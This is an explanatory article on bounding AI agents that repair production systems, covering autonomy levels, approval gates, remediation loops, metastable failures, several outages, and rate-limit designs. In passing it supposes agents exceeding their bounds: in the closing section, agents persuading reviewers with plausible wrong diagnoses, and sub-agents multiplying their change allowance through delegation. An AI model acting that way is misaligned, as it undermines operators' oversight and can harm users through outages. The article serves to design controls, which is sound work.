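# Circuit breakers, rate limits and cool-down periods for AI-initiated changes to production systems

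## Automated repair of production systems and the place of AI agents in it

Circuit breakers, rate limits and cool-down periods are controls on programs that repair running computer systems. Companies that operate websites, payment services and cloud platforms have long let programs restart a failed server or undo a faulty release without waiting for an engineer. For most of that time the programs were scripts that engineers wrote in advance. Some companies now give part of the work to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through tools. A program can repeat a wrong repair quickly enough to turn a small fault into an outage, and the controls are meant to stop it early.

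### Production systems, changes and incidents

A production system is the live system that users depend on. A change is any action that alters its state, such as a restart, a configuration edit, moving traffic from one site to another, or a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier known state. An incident is a period in which the system fails its users, or is about to, and somebody has to respond. The response usually includes a remediation, which is a change that ends or reduces the fault. A remediation carries the same risks as any other change, and is more difficult because it is made in a hurry on a system that already has a fault.

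Operators set a reliability target for each service, for example that 99.9 per cent of requests over 30 days must succeed. The error budget is how much the service can fail in that period and still meet the target. If this service receives ten million requests in the 30 days, its budget is 10,000 failed requests. If traffic is even, a complete outage uses up the budget in about 43 minutes.

Time to mitigate is the time from the start of an incident until it no longer affects users. Mitigation often comes well before anyone understands the cause, because a rollback can restore service without a diagnosis. Automated repair appeals to operators mainly because it can shorten this time.

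The danger lies in the blast radius, the share of users, servers or services that a change can harm. Restarting one server in a thousand puts a thousandth of the fleet at risk. Editing a configuration file that all thousand servers read puts all of them at risk. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, an undated paper on Google's own practice, warn that the speed and scale at which AI operates can make the blast radius of a failure far larger than it would be with human operators. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the discipline of running large systems that Google began over two decades ago. Vendors now sell "SRE agents".)

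### The repair cycle

Whether a person or software makes a repair, it has five steps: observe, diagnose, decide, act and verify. Suppose payments start to fail in an online shop.

Monitoring programs detect the fault first, by collecting error rates, response times and logs and raising an alert when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as when one payment in twenty fails. The next step is diagnosis, or finding out what broke. A release twenty minutes earlier, a full database or a dead network link could each cause the same failed payments.

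The next step is to choose a remediation, and the right choice depends on the timing as well as the fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means taking one group of machines out of the pool that receives traffic. This may be low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk during a regional peak. A person or a program then issues the command. The last step is verification, which means waiting for the command to take effect and checking the measurements again. The cycle ends if payments succeed. Otherwise it starts over with a new diagnosis, and perhaps a second change on top of the first.

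Google's agent, AI Operator, follows the same path. It receives the alert, runs several investigations in parallel, tests hypotheses about the cause and selects a remediation. After attempting the remediation, it waits for a predefined period. If the alert has cleared, it stops; if not, it investigates again and forms a new plan. When it cannot find the cause, or when the case falls outside its operating boundaries, it escalates to an engineer and posts its investigation history for the engineer to work from. According to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the plans its DevOps Agent writes contain the actions to take, ways to validate success and ways to revert the changes.

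### Fixed scripts and AI agents

A fixed script maps a symptom to an action without diagnosing the cause. For example, it might restart any server that fails three health checks in a row. The same symptom always gets the same response, and an engineer can read the script beforehand to see every action it can take. But it works only for failures its author foresaw. If the health checks fail because of a problem in the database behind the servers, the script will keep restarting the servers without fixing the problem.

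An agent works from the symptom back to a cause. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with additions such as a reasoning loop, external tools and a memory. With these it can read the logs after an alert, identify the latest release as the likely cause and roll it back. The next day it can respond to an identical alert by adding capacity, because the logs suggest a different cause. Operators want this flexibility, but it means that nobody can predict from the alert alone what the agent will do.

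Yang and colleagues tested early agents on small jobs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Because the agents' behaviour varied from run to run, they ran each job of creating virtual machines eight times with different prompts. An agent that typed commands completed all of these runs, in 1.6 steps on average. An agent that clicked through the web console completed a third of them, and its successful runs took 46 steps. Across the study, the agents were fairly reliable on small tasks but made more errors when a task needed several steps. The models were of the GPT-4 generation and have long been surpassed, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

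The link between steps and errors is partly arithmetic, though, and better models do not remove it. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* quotes Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, as saying that an agent that errs once in a thousand steps has about a 35 per cent chance of success over 1,000 steps (the exact figure is nearer 37). The calculation assumes that any single error spoils the result and that nothing catches it. An agent that verifies each repair should do better, provided it reads its own checks correctly. Garman was introducing AWS Greenlight, which AWS sells as the answer to this problem.

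Engineers can review a repair script once, line by line, but an agent has no equivalent lines to review, and its diagnosis may be wrong even if it reads well. To keep an agent's repairs within bounds, engineers can instead decide in advance which kinds of changes it may make, how many, how close together, and what happens after a bad one.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out five levels of autonomy for agents in the cycle. The levels differ in who investigates, who approves a change, who carries it out and who directs a repair that takes several steps.

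| Level | Investigates | Approves | Acts | Directs a multi-step repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial autonomy | Automation | Human | Automation | Human |
| L3, high autonomy | Automation | Automation | Automation | Human |
| L4, full autonomy | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

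At L1, the agent advises the engineer. Google's Incident Hypothesis tool, for example, gives the on-call engineer one credible lead on the cause and steps to check it. At L2, the agent prepares the change and can carry it out, but only after a person approves the plan. At L3, the agent can act without approval in specific, well-defined scenarios, while people still handle novel cases. At L4, the system can try one remediation, watch the effect, switch to another or undo the first, and keep working on the incident until the service is stable.

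Google's engineers call the step from L2 to L3 critical because from L3 on, changes reach production without a person approving them in real time. An agent reaches L3 one scenario at a time, through sustained success on past incidents for which engineers have confirmed the correct remediation. It gets no credit for a general suggestion to "roll back" when it should have named the exact program and version. Even at L3, its requests go through an actuation gateway, a separate service that checks every agent's changes and returns the decision to a person when the risk looks high.

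AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must review and accept what it proposes, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it makes the change alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that it has run on thousands of incidents. Their paper is good evidence that a very large operator lets an agent change production systems without approval, but they do not report how many incidents ended in an unapproved change or how many of those changes did harm. One of their illustrations shows a run in which the agent got the cause wrong and failed to fix the fault.

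### How far autonomous repair had spread by December 2026

Outside Google, the best-documented products at the end of 2026 started and carried out investigations on their own but left the decision to a person. InfoQ (2026) reported on the spring general release of AWS DevOps Agent and quoted AWS's description of an agent that begins work as soon as an alarm or a ticket arrives. AWS conceded in a blog post that recommendations at that stage were "only half the story", because someone still had to read the findings and then write, test and deploy the fix.

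Some products are designed to propose repairs but not carry them out. In the autumn, New Relic, which sells monitoring software, released a public preview of an agent for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across clusters of machines. According to DQ Channels, the agent looks for the root cause of a problem and writes remediation code, which engineers then review and run themselves. On 1 December, New Relic announced a link between its agents and AWS's. According to the company's press release, *New Relic Unveils Agent-to-Agent Integration with AWS DevOps Agent* (TMCnet, 2026), the two can investigate incidents together.

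According to AWS's *Document history*, AWS DevOps Agent became generally available on 30 March, added remediation proposals to the investigation view on 27 July, and gained "directed actions", with which it can execute a remediation plan, on 25 August. A person must approve each such change, which makes this L2 on Google's scale. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a reference page for programmers, describes how the agent pauses before the action and resumes when it receives the decision, APPROVED or REJECTED.

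Takayama (2026) tested this in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* by deliberately breaking a demonstration system. The first fault was the deletion of a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent's plan included adding such a rule, but the agent could not carry it out because the operation was not on AWS's list of those it may perform. In a second trial, the fault was in a network route. The agent asked for approval, and after Takayama gave it, the agent created the route and the application recovered. AWS also makes the agent refuse to delete resources, even when the operator approves the deletion. Two staged faults are little evidence of reliability, but they confirm that by late August a customer could have an agent diagnose a live fault and, after one click of approval, repair it.

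Vendors' claims from October to December go beyond this and are less clear. NeuBird, a start-up, introduced an agent that acts as incident commander, the person who runs the response. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports a broadcast interview in which the company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, said that the agent can help build a security patch and roll it out autonomously in "milliseconds to seconds", under the customer's "approvals and gates". If a gate requires a person to read a request, the rollout cannot take milliseconds, so that speed applies only to customers who have removed human approval. TheCUBE, which conducted the interview, was also a paid media partner of the conference where it took place.

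PagerDuty, whose software alerts engineers on duty, is vaguer about its new agent, Paige. In ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’*, a company vice-president presents Paige as a way to automate remediation and expects agents and humans to manage incidents together, but does not say whether Paige makes changes without approval. Honeycomb (2026), another monitoring company, announced agents in November that "act only within set limits". In early December AWS presented AWS Ops Agent, a successor to DevOps Agent. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, a machine-written news item, reports that it can "help investigate and resolve issues", which could mean either proposing fixes or making them.

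Customers appear cautious about AI agents. ITWeb reports that most organisations keep a person in the loop to check each step an agent takes, and Garman said that customers commonly cite a lack of trust as what keeps agents out of production. Delta Air Lines runs its agents under human supervision, according to MarketBeat. Both reports cover agents of every kind, including many that do no repair work, so they give only a rough idea of how operations teams use them.

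The pressure to remove the approval step comes from the volume of changes and incidents. Google's engineers are preparing for up to four times as many code changes as AI coding tools spread, and they argue that manual operations cannot keep pace. In a New Relic survey carried by TMCnet, 78 per cent of leaders reported more incidents after deploying AI-generated code. New Relic sells a remedy for such incidents, so the figure calls for some caution. Still, if incidents multiply while teams stay the same size, waiting for human approval will take up a growing share of the time to mitigate.

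### What each control bounds

Human approval catches bad changes and also limits how quickly an agent can make them. A person can approve only so many changes in an hour, will probably stop if the last two made matters worse, and tends to look at the graphs for a while before trying again. An operator who moves an agent from L2 to L3 loses all of these safeguards at once unless explicit rules replace them.

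A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given period. If an agent may restart five servers an hour, the limit refuses or delays the sixth restart, whether or not the first five helped. A circuit breaker stops the agent from continuing after bad results. If three restarts in a row leave the error rate unchanged, for example, the breaker blocks further restarts until a test succeeds or a person allows them again. A cool-down period sets a minimum wait between actions. After one restart, the agent might have to wait ten minutes before the next, so that the first has time to show its effect.

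None of the three controls can replace the others. With only a rate limit, an agent could make all five of its restarts within a minute, and all of them could be mistaken. With only a cool-down, it could make a harmful change every ten minutes until morning. A breaker would stop those changes, but it trips only after bad results, so the first harmful change will already have reached users.

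## How automated repairs make failures worse

A single wrong repair usually does limited damage. The damage grows when a repair worsens the symptom that triggered it, because the symptom can then trigger the same repair again. This cycle is a remediation loop. Most of what engineers know about it comes from automation much simpler than an AI agent.

### The remediation loop

Suppose a service runs on 100 servers. A program called a load balancer divides incoming requests evenly among them, so each server runs at 70 per cent of capacity. Every few seconds, a monitoring program sends each server a small test request, called a health check. A server running above 85 per cent of capacity responds too slowly and fails the check. A repair program treats every server that fails as broken and takes it out of service.

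When a server is removed, the others take on its work, so the load on each one, as a fraction of its capacity, is 70 divided by the number of servers left.

| Servers removed | Servers left | Load on each | Health check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70.0% | pass |
| 10 | 90 | 77.8% | pass |
| 17 | 83 | 84.3% | pass |
| 18 | 82 | 85.4% | fail |
| 30 | 70 | 100% | fail |

Now suppose that faulty disks break 18 servers, and the program removes them one at a time. The first 17 removals help because fewer users reach a broken server, and every working server still passes its check. The eighteenth removal is also correct, but it raises the load on the 82 good servers to 85.4 per cent of capacity, so they all fail their next check and the program starts to remove them too. After the thirtieth removal, the remaining servers have no spare capacity, and any further removal overloads them. If nobody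 intervenes, the whole service goes down.

New disks will not end the failure, because a server that returns to a nearly empty pool receives far more traffic than it can handle, fails its check and is taken out of service again. The operator has to bring back at least 83 servers together or turn some users away. With 40 servers back, the operator could admit only about 48 per cent of the usual traffic without pushing them over the 85 per cent limit.

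Four conditions produce this collapse. The repair program acts on a misleading signal, since a failed check can mean that a server is broken or merely that it is busy, and removal is the wrong remedy for a busy one. The healthy servers and the sick ones share a resource, in this case the traffic, so whatever the program takes from one server lands on the rest. Nothing bounds the repetition: the program will remove the fiftieth server as readily as the first. (A capacity floor of 83 servers would have refused the eighteenth removal, at the price of leaving one broken machine in service.)

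The remaining condition is a delay before the effects show. Load figures are often averages over several minutes. With a five-minute average, a program that removes a server every ten seconds can remove 30 servers before the average fully reflects the first removal. The system in the example would collapse even without a delay, because the eighteenth removal crosses the line. But with a delay, a person watching the graph may not see the load approaching the line until it is too late to prevent the collapse.

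### Metastable failure

The new disks remove the original fault, but the service is still down. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes this pattern as a distinct class of failure, in which a feedback loop sustains an overload after the event that triggered it has ended. According to the paper, such failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict, and building systems that withstand unknown ones is an open problem. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research know this kind of problem well.

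*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a model of load and capacity. The slides for the talk illustrate it with a retry storm. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task on the same machines temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out, clients resend them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because requests are still timing out and clients are still resending them. An operator who stopped the background task would have removed the trigger without ending the outage.

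Whether a system can fall into this state depends on how much load it carries in normal times. Huang and colleagues define a boundary:

C_stable = C_norm / (w_L × w_C)

Here C_norm is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. A system whose normal load is below C_stable always recovers once the trigger is gone. A system whose normal load is above C_stable is vulnerable. It runs well until a large enough trigger causes a failure that continues after the trigger is gone.

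In the retry storm, w_L is 2 and w_C is 1, so the boundary is 500 requests a second, and the service was receiving 700. At 450 it would have recovered by itself, because even the doubled load of 900 fits within the restored capacity. If clients may retry twice, the load can triple and the boundary drops to 333, and if they may retry indefinitely, no load is safe.

Operators knowingly run vulnerable systems because the alternative is expensive. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles nine in ten. The operator then needs much less database capacity, as long as the cache works.

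A repair program that removes servers affects w_C. If it may remove all 100 servers in the earlier example, w_C has no upper limit, and by the formula no amount of traffic is low enough to be safe. If it may remove at most 17, capacity cannot fall below 83 servers' worth of work, which becomes the boundary. The normal load of 70 is below this boundary, so the pool recovers once the trigger is gone. Limiting the number of removals can therefore rule out the self-sustaining failure, while slowing them would only postpone it.

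Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They found 21 and added one from inside Twitter. These failures were a small share of the reports, but they were severe. They included at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade and one outage at IBM that lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Many of the reports contained little detail, so the researchers had to judge for themselves whether a loop was present, and they marked several cases as only plausible.

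In the cases studied, engineers usually began by fixing the trigger, for example by rolling back a faulty configuration, probably because they mistook the trigger for the root cause. Fixing the trigger does not stop a loop that has already taken hold. In more than half of the cases, engineers shed load by refusing or throttling part of the incoming work. Others added capacity or changed a policy, such as the number of retries.

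Ordinary maintenance can also trigger a failure. In one failure of Apache Cassandra, a distributed database, engineers were restarting servers in turn. While a server was down, the others carried its load. When it came back, they had to help it catch up on the data it had missed, on top of their own work. A restart is perhaps the most common automated repair, and on a busy system it can use up capacity both while the server is down and after it returns.

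Predicting these failures has become somewhat more practical since then. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and service emulators, and shows on a simple example how an engineer can work out when a service becomes vulnerable. Someone still has to model the service, including any automation that acts on it.

### The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025

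Several of these mechanisms occurred one after another during a long outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region in the autumn of 2025. The automation involved was conventional, not AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage hour by hour. All times are in Pacific Daylight Time.

#### An old plan overwrites a new one

DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the directory that translates names into numeric network addresses. Machines constantly join and leave DynamoDB's fleet, so AWS uses automation to keep the DNS records current. One program, the DNS Planner, periodically writes a plan listing the load balancers and each one's share of traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue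 if one fails.

An Enactor checks only once, before it applies a plan, that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to each of DynamoDB's endpoints, the addresses clients use to reach the service, and retries wherever another Enactor blocks it. This normally takes little time.

On the night of 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to every endpoint. The second Enactor then started a clean-up routine, which deletes plans much older than the current one. At about that moment the slow Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and, relying on a check that had been correct when made but was now long out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one. The clean-up routine then deleted the old plan because of its age, even though it was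 now in use, which removed every address for the endpoint.

The deletion, at 23:48, also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so the automation could not repair its own error and engineers had to correct the records by hand. The engineers had identified the DNS fault by 0:38 and restored all the records by 2:25. Customers were able to reconnect over the next 15 minutes.

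#### The lease system collapses

Restoring DynamoDB removed the trigger, but the outage lasted almost 12 more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease, or time-limited claim, on each physical server that hosts them. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager maintains each lease by checking on the server every few minutes. Those checks rely on DynamoDB, so leases across the region slowly expired while the database was unreachable. Running virtual machines stayed up, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

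At 2:25 DropletWorkflow Manager began re-establishing leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the work timed out before it finished, and each failure queued another attempt. The system was busy but made no progress, a condition AWS calls "congestive collapse". This closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the repair work itself was now causing the overload.

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several things, taking care not to make matters worse, and at 4:14 they throttled incoming work and began restarting selected DropletWorkflow Manager hosts. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease. As in most of the cases Huang and colleagues collected, the service recovered after its operators cut the load.

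#### Health checks remove good capacity

EC2 could start new virtual machines again, but the system that distributes their network configurations had hours of backlog. So for a while, EC2 was starting machines that could not yet communicate properly.

Automated repairs worsened a failure in Network Load Balancer, the AWS service that spreads connections over customers' machines. Its health-check system brought new machines into service before their network configuration had fully arrived. As a result, checks alternated between failing and passing even where the load balancer and the machines behind it were healthy. The automation removed capacity from DNS after each failure and restored it after each success. This switching increased the load on the health-check system until it slowed down, and the delayed checks triggered an automatic failover that steers traffic away from an entire group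 of data centres. The failover took more capacity out of service, and users saw connection errors where too little was left for an application's traffic.

All four conditions of the remediation loop were present. The checks were misleading, the network configuration arrived late, the load balancers depended on one health-check system, and there was no adequate limit on how much capacity failovers could remove.

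AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which let all the healthy capacity return to service, and the connection errors stopped. This recovery is unusually direct evidence that the automated repair had become the cause of the harm. Engineers switched failover back on at 14:09, soon after EC2 had recovered. Until then, the service could not have failed over automatically if there had been a real failure in one of the data centres.

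#### Repairs that wait for replacements

Automated repairs harmed two other services by removing machines on the assumption that new ones would replace them. One was Lambda, which runs small programs for customers. From 7:04, automation terminated some of Lambda's machines after load-balancer checks failed. EC2 was still struggling to launch replacements, so Lambda ran short of capacity, and engineers throttled its background work to protect requests that someone was waiting for.

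Redshift, a data warehouse, had a slower version of the same problem. Redshift's automation replaces a machine when its credentials expire. Because launches were impaired, the replacements stalled halfway and left their clusters in a "modifying" state, in which customers could not query them. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 on 20 October and restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

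#### Throttles and new limits

By 10:36 virtual machines were launching normally again, but engineers kept the throttles on requests to EC2. They began to relax the throttles at 11:23, and all EC2 operations were back to normal at 13:50. Keeping the throttles on delayed full service for customers but avoided the risk of a second collapse. AWS does not estimate how likely that collapse was, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the delay was justified.

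AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protections against applying a wrong plan. For Network Load Balancer, it promised a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. For EC2, it promised to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue. It gave no figures for either limit. Both would respond to the volume of work or change regardless of its cause, so they should help against faults that AWS has not yet found.

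### Reddit in 2016 and Amazon S3 in 2017

In the summer of 2016, automation at the discussion site Reddit removed about a third of the site's servers. Neil Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure team, described the incident at a conference the following year. Reddit used an autoscaler, a program that adds servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. The autoscaler also replaced servers that seemed to have died. It determined which servers were alive by reading a registry in which each server recorded its own presence.

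Engineers were moving this registry to a new network. According to Williams, in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, they planned to stop the autoscaler, point every server to the new registry, and then restart the autoscaler. They had switched about a third of the servers when Puppet, a tool that resets machines to their specified configuration every half hour, detected that the autoscaler was off and restarted it. The autoscaler was still reading the old registry, which no longer listed those servers, so it terminated them as unhealthy.

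Reddit's autoscaler shut down "hundreds of servers", according to the slides for Williams's talk *Reddit's Architecture* (2017). Some were cache servers, and their replacements started empty, so requests that the caches would have answered went to the databases and overwhelmed them. Reddit was down for more than an hour on 11 August 2016 and took about three hours to return to normal (The Register, 2016). An extract from an engineering handbook, O'Reilly's *Governor*, describes the autoscaler shutting down nearly every machine, but Williams's figure is better because he was there.

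A misleading signal and the lack of any limit on terminations were enough to cause this failure. It was not a loop, because the autoscaler's terminations did not make more servers look unhealthy. Both programs worked as intended. Puppet restored a service that had stopped, and the autoscaler replaced servers that seemed dead. Williams concluded that before a program terminates servers, it should check whether it is terminating a large percentage of them. Reddit planned for its next autoscaler to block actions that affect too many servers at once.

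Reddit had experienced a true remediation loop a few months earlier. Its comment system stored the reply structure of each discussion and recomputed it automatically when it found a gap, such as a reply whose parent comment was missing. During a major news event, one discussion grew so large that it slowed comments across the site, so engineers gave it its own processing queue. New replies in that queue were then processed before older comments still waiting in the main queue. This left gaps in the structure, and every view of the page added another request to recompute it. The requests filled the memory of the system that held all of Reddit's queues, and voting, commenting and posting stopped. Engineers had to restart that system, which lost the messages in it. Reddit now caps the length of each queue. Williams said that with such a cap, that one discussion would have suffered while the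 rest of the site kept working.

An engineer's mistake caused the outage of Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, on 28 February 2017. While investigating a slow billing system, the engineer ran a command from an established playbook to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer entered one input incorrectly and the command removed many more. Two essential subsystems, including the one that tracks where every stored object is, lost so much capacity that both needed a full restart. AWS had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected. The mistake happened at 9:37 Pacific time, and S3 was not working normally until 13:54.

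AWS attributed the scale of the outage to the tool, which let the engineer remove too much capacity too quickly. It changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. These safeguards work the same way whether the faulty instruction comes from an engineer, a script or an AI agent. Eight years later AWS was promising a similar limit for its load balancers, which suggests that even a company that understands the lesson well may not apply it everywhere.

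### How often people have to step in

Famous outages are poor evidence of how often automation leaves people with work to do. The VOID, a project that collects public reports of software incidents, has tried to measure this. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) describes a search of more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "retry storm" and "self-heal". The search found 459 reports, of which 189 remained after a first round of classification.

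For each incident, the researchers then recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or formed part of the solution. An incident could involve several of these roles. People had to intervene by hand to resolve 75 per cent of the incidents, or about 140 of the 189.

The figure suggests that when an incident involving automation becomes serious enough to write up, the automation seldom ends it alone. It does not show that automated repair fails three times in four, because companies mostly write public reports about outages that hurt their customers, not about restarts that worked. The search terms also cover alerting, load balancing and software delivery as well as repair. Operators who plan to rely on automatic repair still need people who can take over.

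Those people will face the hardest cases. Nash draws on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that fixing a system after a failure is likely to take more knowledge than running it normally. The collapse of the lease system at AWS supports her argument. Engineers with deep knowledge of EC2 had no procedure to follow and needed almost two hours, from 2:25 to 4:14, to find the steps that worked.

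### What changes with an AI agent

None of these outages involved an AI agent, so any lesson for agents is an inference. An agent that reads the logs of the 100 servers might notice that 82 of them are busy rather than broken, and add capacity where the script would keep removing it. It might also see that the trouble began with the last removal, and undo it. Agents may well start fewer loops than scripts do, but the loops they do start will probably be harder to recognise.

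An operator can guard against a loop in a restart script by counting restarts. An agent might instead restart ten servers, drain one site, roll back a release and then shorten a timeout. Each of these actions can reduce the working capacity of the same service, at least for a time, but none repeats an earlier one. A check for the same command three times in a row would not detect the loss of capacity.

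A plausible but wrong diagnosis can also keep a loop going. Suppose a new release went out 20 minutes before the 82 servers began to fail. The timing points to the release, and an agent could support that theory with real log entries. If the rollback restarts the servers in batches, it takes capacity from a pool that has none to spare. The symptom gets worse, which gives the agent new evidence for its next theory. Engineers make the same mistake when they take a trigger for the cause. But unlike a script, an agent can explain its diagnosis, and a good explanation may persuade a reviewer to approve the next change.

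The last difference appears when a company runs many agents. Agents that use the same language model and similar instructions are likely to misread the same signal in the same way at nearly the same time. Suppose four agents look after different applications that share the 100 servers, and each may remove no more than five. Each sees slow responses, concludes that some servers are faulty and removes five. No agent has exceeded its limit, but together they have removed 20 servers, two more than it takes to start the collapse.

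## Rate limits on changes

A rate limiter only counts changes, so it still works when an agent has misdiagnosed the fault, but it also lets through any harmful change that keeps the count within the limit.

### The token bucket

The token bucket is a rate limiter with two settings, a bucket size b and a refill rate r. It works as follows:

1. The limiter starts with b tokens and records the time.
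2. When an agent requests a change, the limiter multiplies the time since its last update by r and adds that many tokens, discarding any above b.
3. If the bucket holds at least one token, the limiter removes one and allows the change.
4. If the bucket holds less than one token, the limiter refuses the change or makes it wait. With x tokens in the bucket, the next whole token is (1 − x)/r away.

A token bucket that holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a minute allows at most b + r·t changes in any period of t minutes, however the agent times its requests. The bucket has at most b tokens when the period begins and gains at most r·t during it, and each change uses one token. With b = 5 and r = 0.5, an agent can make five changes at once and at most 35 in an hour.

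The bucket size b sets the largest burst, and the refill rate r sets the long-run pace. An empty bucket takes b/r to refill, which is ten minutes with these settings, so an agent that pauses for ten minutes can make a full burst again. A loop that makes one change every two minutes never runs out of tokens and could make 720 changes in a day. To stop a loop this slow, an operator needs another limit that counts changes over a longer period.

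### Sliding windows, concurrency caps and capacity floors

A sliding window allows at most n changes in any period of length w. The limiter keeps the times of the last n changes and refuses a new one until the oldest of them is at least w old. This is stricter than a token bucket with the same long-run pace. A bucket of five tokens that refills at five an hour allows ten changes in its first hour, five at once and five more as tokens arrive, while a sliding window of five an hour allows five. But after a burst, the agent may have to wait almost the full hour for its next change, even if that change is urgent. Some limiters use a simpler fixed window, whose count returns to zero on the hour, so an agent could make five changes at 10:59 and five more at 11:00.

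Cloudflare (2024), which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, combines several limits in a system that repairs Cloudflare's servers using scripted workflows, not AI agents. In the company's example configuration, a workflow may not run twice at the same time within a 15-minute window, may start at most once an hour, and may run at most three times a day. The hourly limit alone would permit 24 runs a day, so the daily limit is needed to restrict a workflow that keeps repeating slowly. Cloudflare does not say whether a day means a calendar day or the preceding 24 hours. If the count restarts at midnight, six runs could fall within about five hours. Its engineers regard a task that triggers too often as a sign of a wider problem that may need human attention.

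A concurrency cap limits how many changes can be in progress at once. If the cap is k and each change takes d minutes, an agent makes at most k/d changes a minute, so it slows down when changes take longer. The cap's effect depends on when a change counts as finished. If a removal counts as finished once the server has left the pool, the agent can start the next one immediately. If it counts as finished only when a working replacement has joined, a cap of 17 keeps the agent from having more than 17 servers out of service at once.

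A capacity floor blocks any change that would take a service below a set capacity, even if the agent works slowly. It also accounts for servers lost for other reasons, which a concurrency cap does not. If ten servers in a pool of 100 lose power, a floor of 83 allows seven more removals, while a cap of 17 still allows 17.

### The 100 servers under each limit

In the earlier example of 100 servers, removing the eighteenth broken server overloaded the 82 good ones and started the collapse. Suppose the repair program finds all 18 broken servers at minute 0, tries to remove one every ten seconds, and gets no replacements. When it removes the eighteenth depends on the rate limit.

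| Control | Setting | Eighteenth removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | just before minute 3 |
| Concurrency cap | one at a time, each taking a minute | minute 18 |
| Token bucket | b = 5, r = 0.5 a minute | minute 26 |
| Sliding window | five in any ten minutes | minute 30 |
| Capacity floor | 83 servers | never |

With the token bucket, the program uses its first five tokens within a minute and then removes a server every two minutes. The load on each remaining server is 77.8 per cent of capacity at minute 10 and 82.4 per cent at minute 20. At minute 26 it passes 85 per cent and the good servers start to fail their checks. The limit gives engineers about 23 more minutes to respond, and they can see the load rising on a graph. This helps only if someone is watching, so the limiter should alert an engineer when the bucket is first empty, in the first minute, rather than when the pool fails.

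Any refill rate above zero only delays the collapse, because the eighteenth removal still comes at (18 − b)/r minutes. Halving r to 0.25 delays that removal to minute 52, but the 17 useful removals then take 48 minutes, during which users keep reaching broken servers. With r at zero, the bucket becomes a fixed allowance of five removals that a person has to renew.

If each removed server is replaced within D minutes, the program never has more than b + r·D servers missing. For D = 20 that is 15, and the pool survives. A rate limit can therefore protect capacity as long as replacements arrive on time, which they did not for Lambda in the AWS outage of October 2025. A floor would still have worked there, because it is based on the number of servers actually present.

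A floor of 83 servers is right only for the traffic in the example. If traffic rises from 70 to 75 servers' worth of work, the pool needs 89 servers to keep each one below 85 per cent. With only 83, each would run at about 90 per cent. An operator can set the floor for the busiest hour, which blocks some harmless repairs at night, or recalculate it from current traffic, which adds another measurement that can be wrong.

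A floor also doesn't prevent a program with a wrong diagnosis from removing 17 good servers in under three minutes, if enough servers remain to meet the floor. A faulty configuration edit may also break every server without removing any. Operators therefore have reason to combine a floor with a rate limit, as AWS did when it repaired its server-removal tool after the 2017 S3 outage.

### What to count

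A limit needs a scope as well as a number. Five changes an hour could mean five by one agent, to one service, in one region, of one type or across the whole fleet.

Counting by agent is the obvious choice, and it contains a single faulty agent. It fails when many agents act together, because the bound for m agents is m times the bound for one. The four agents in the earlier example could remove 20 servers from the shared pool without any of them exceeding a limit of five. Cutting each bucket to four tokens hardly helps. The agents can still remove 16 servers at once, and each gets another token two minutes later, so the eighteenth removal comes at minute 2 instead of minute 26. The number of agents may also not be fixed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google's AI Operator can start sub-agents for deeper analysis. If a company let such sub-agents make changes and gave each its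 own bucket, an agent could multiply its allowance by delegating.

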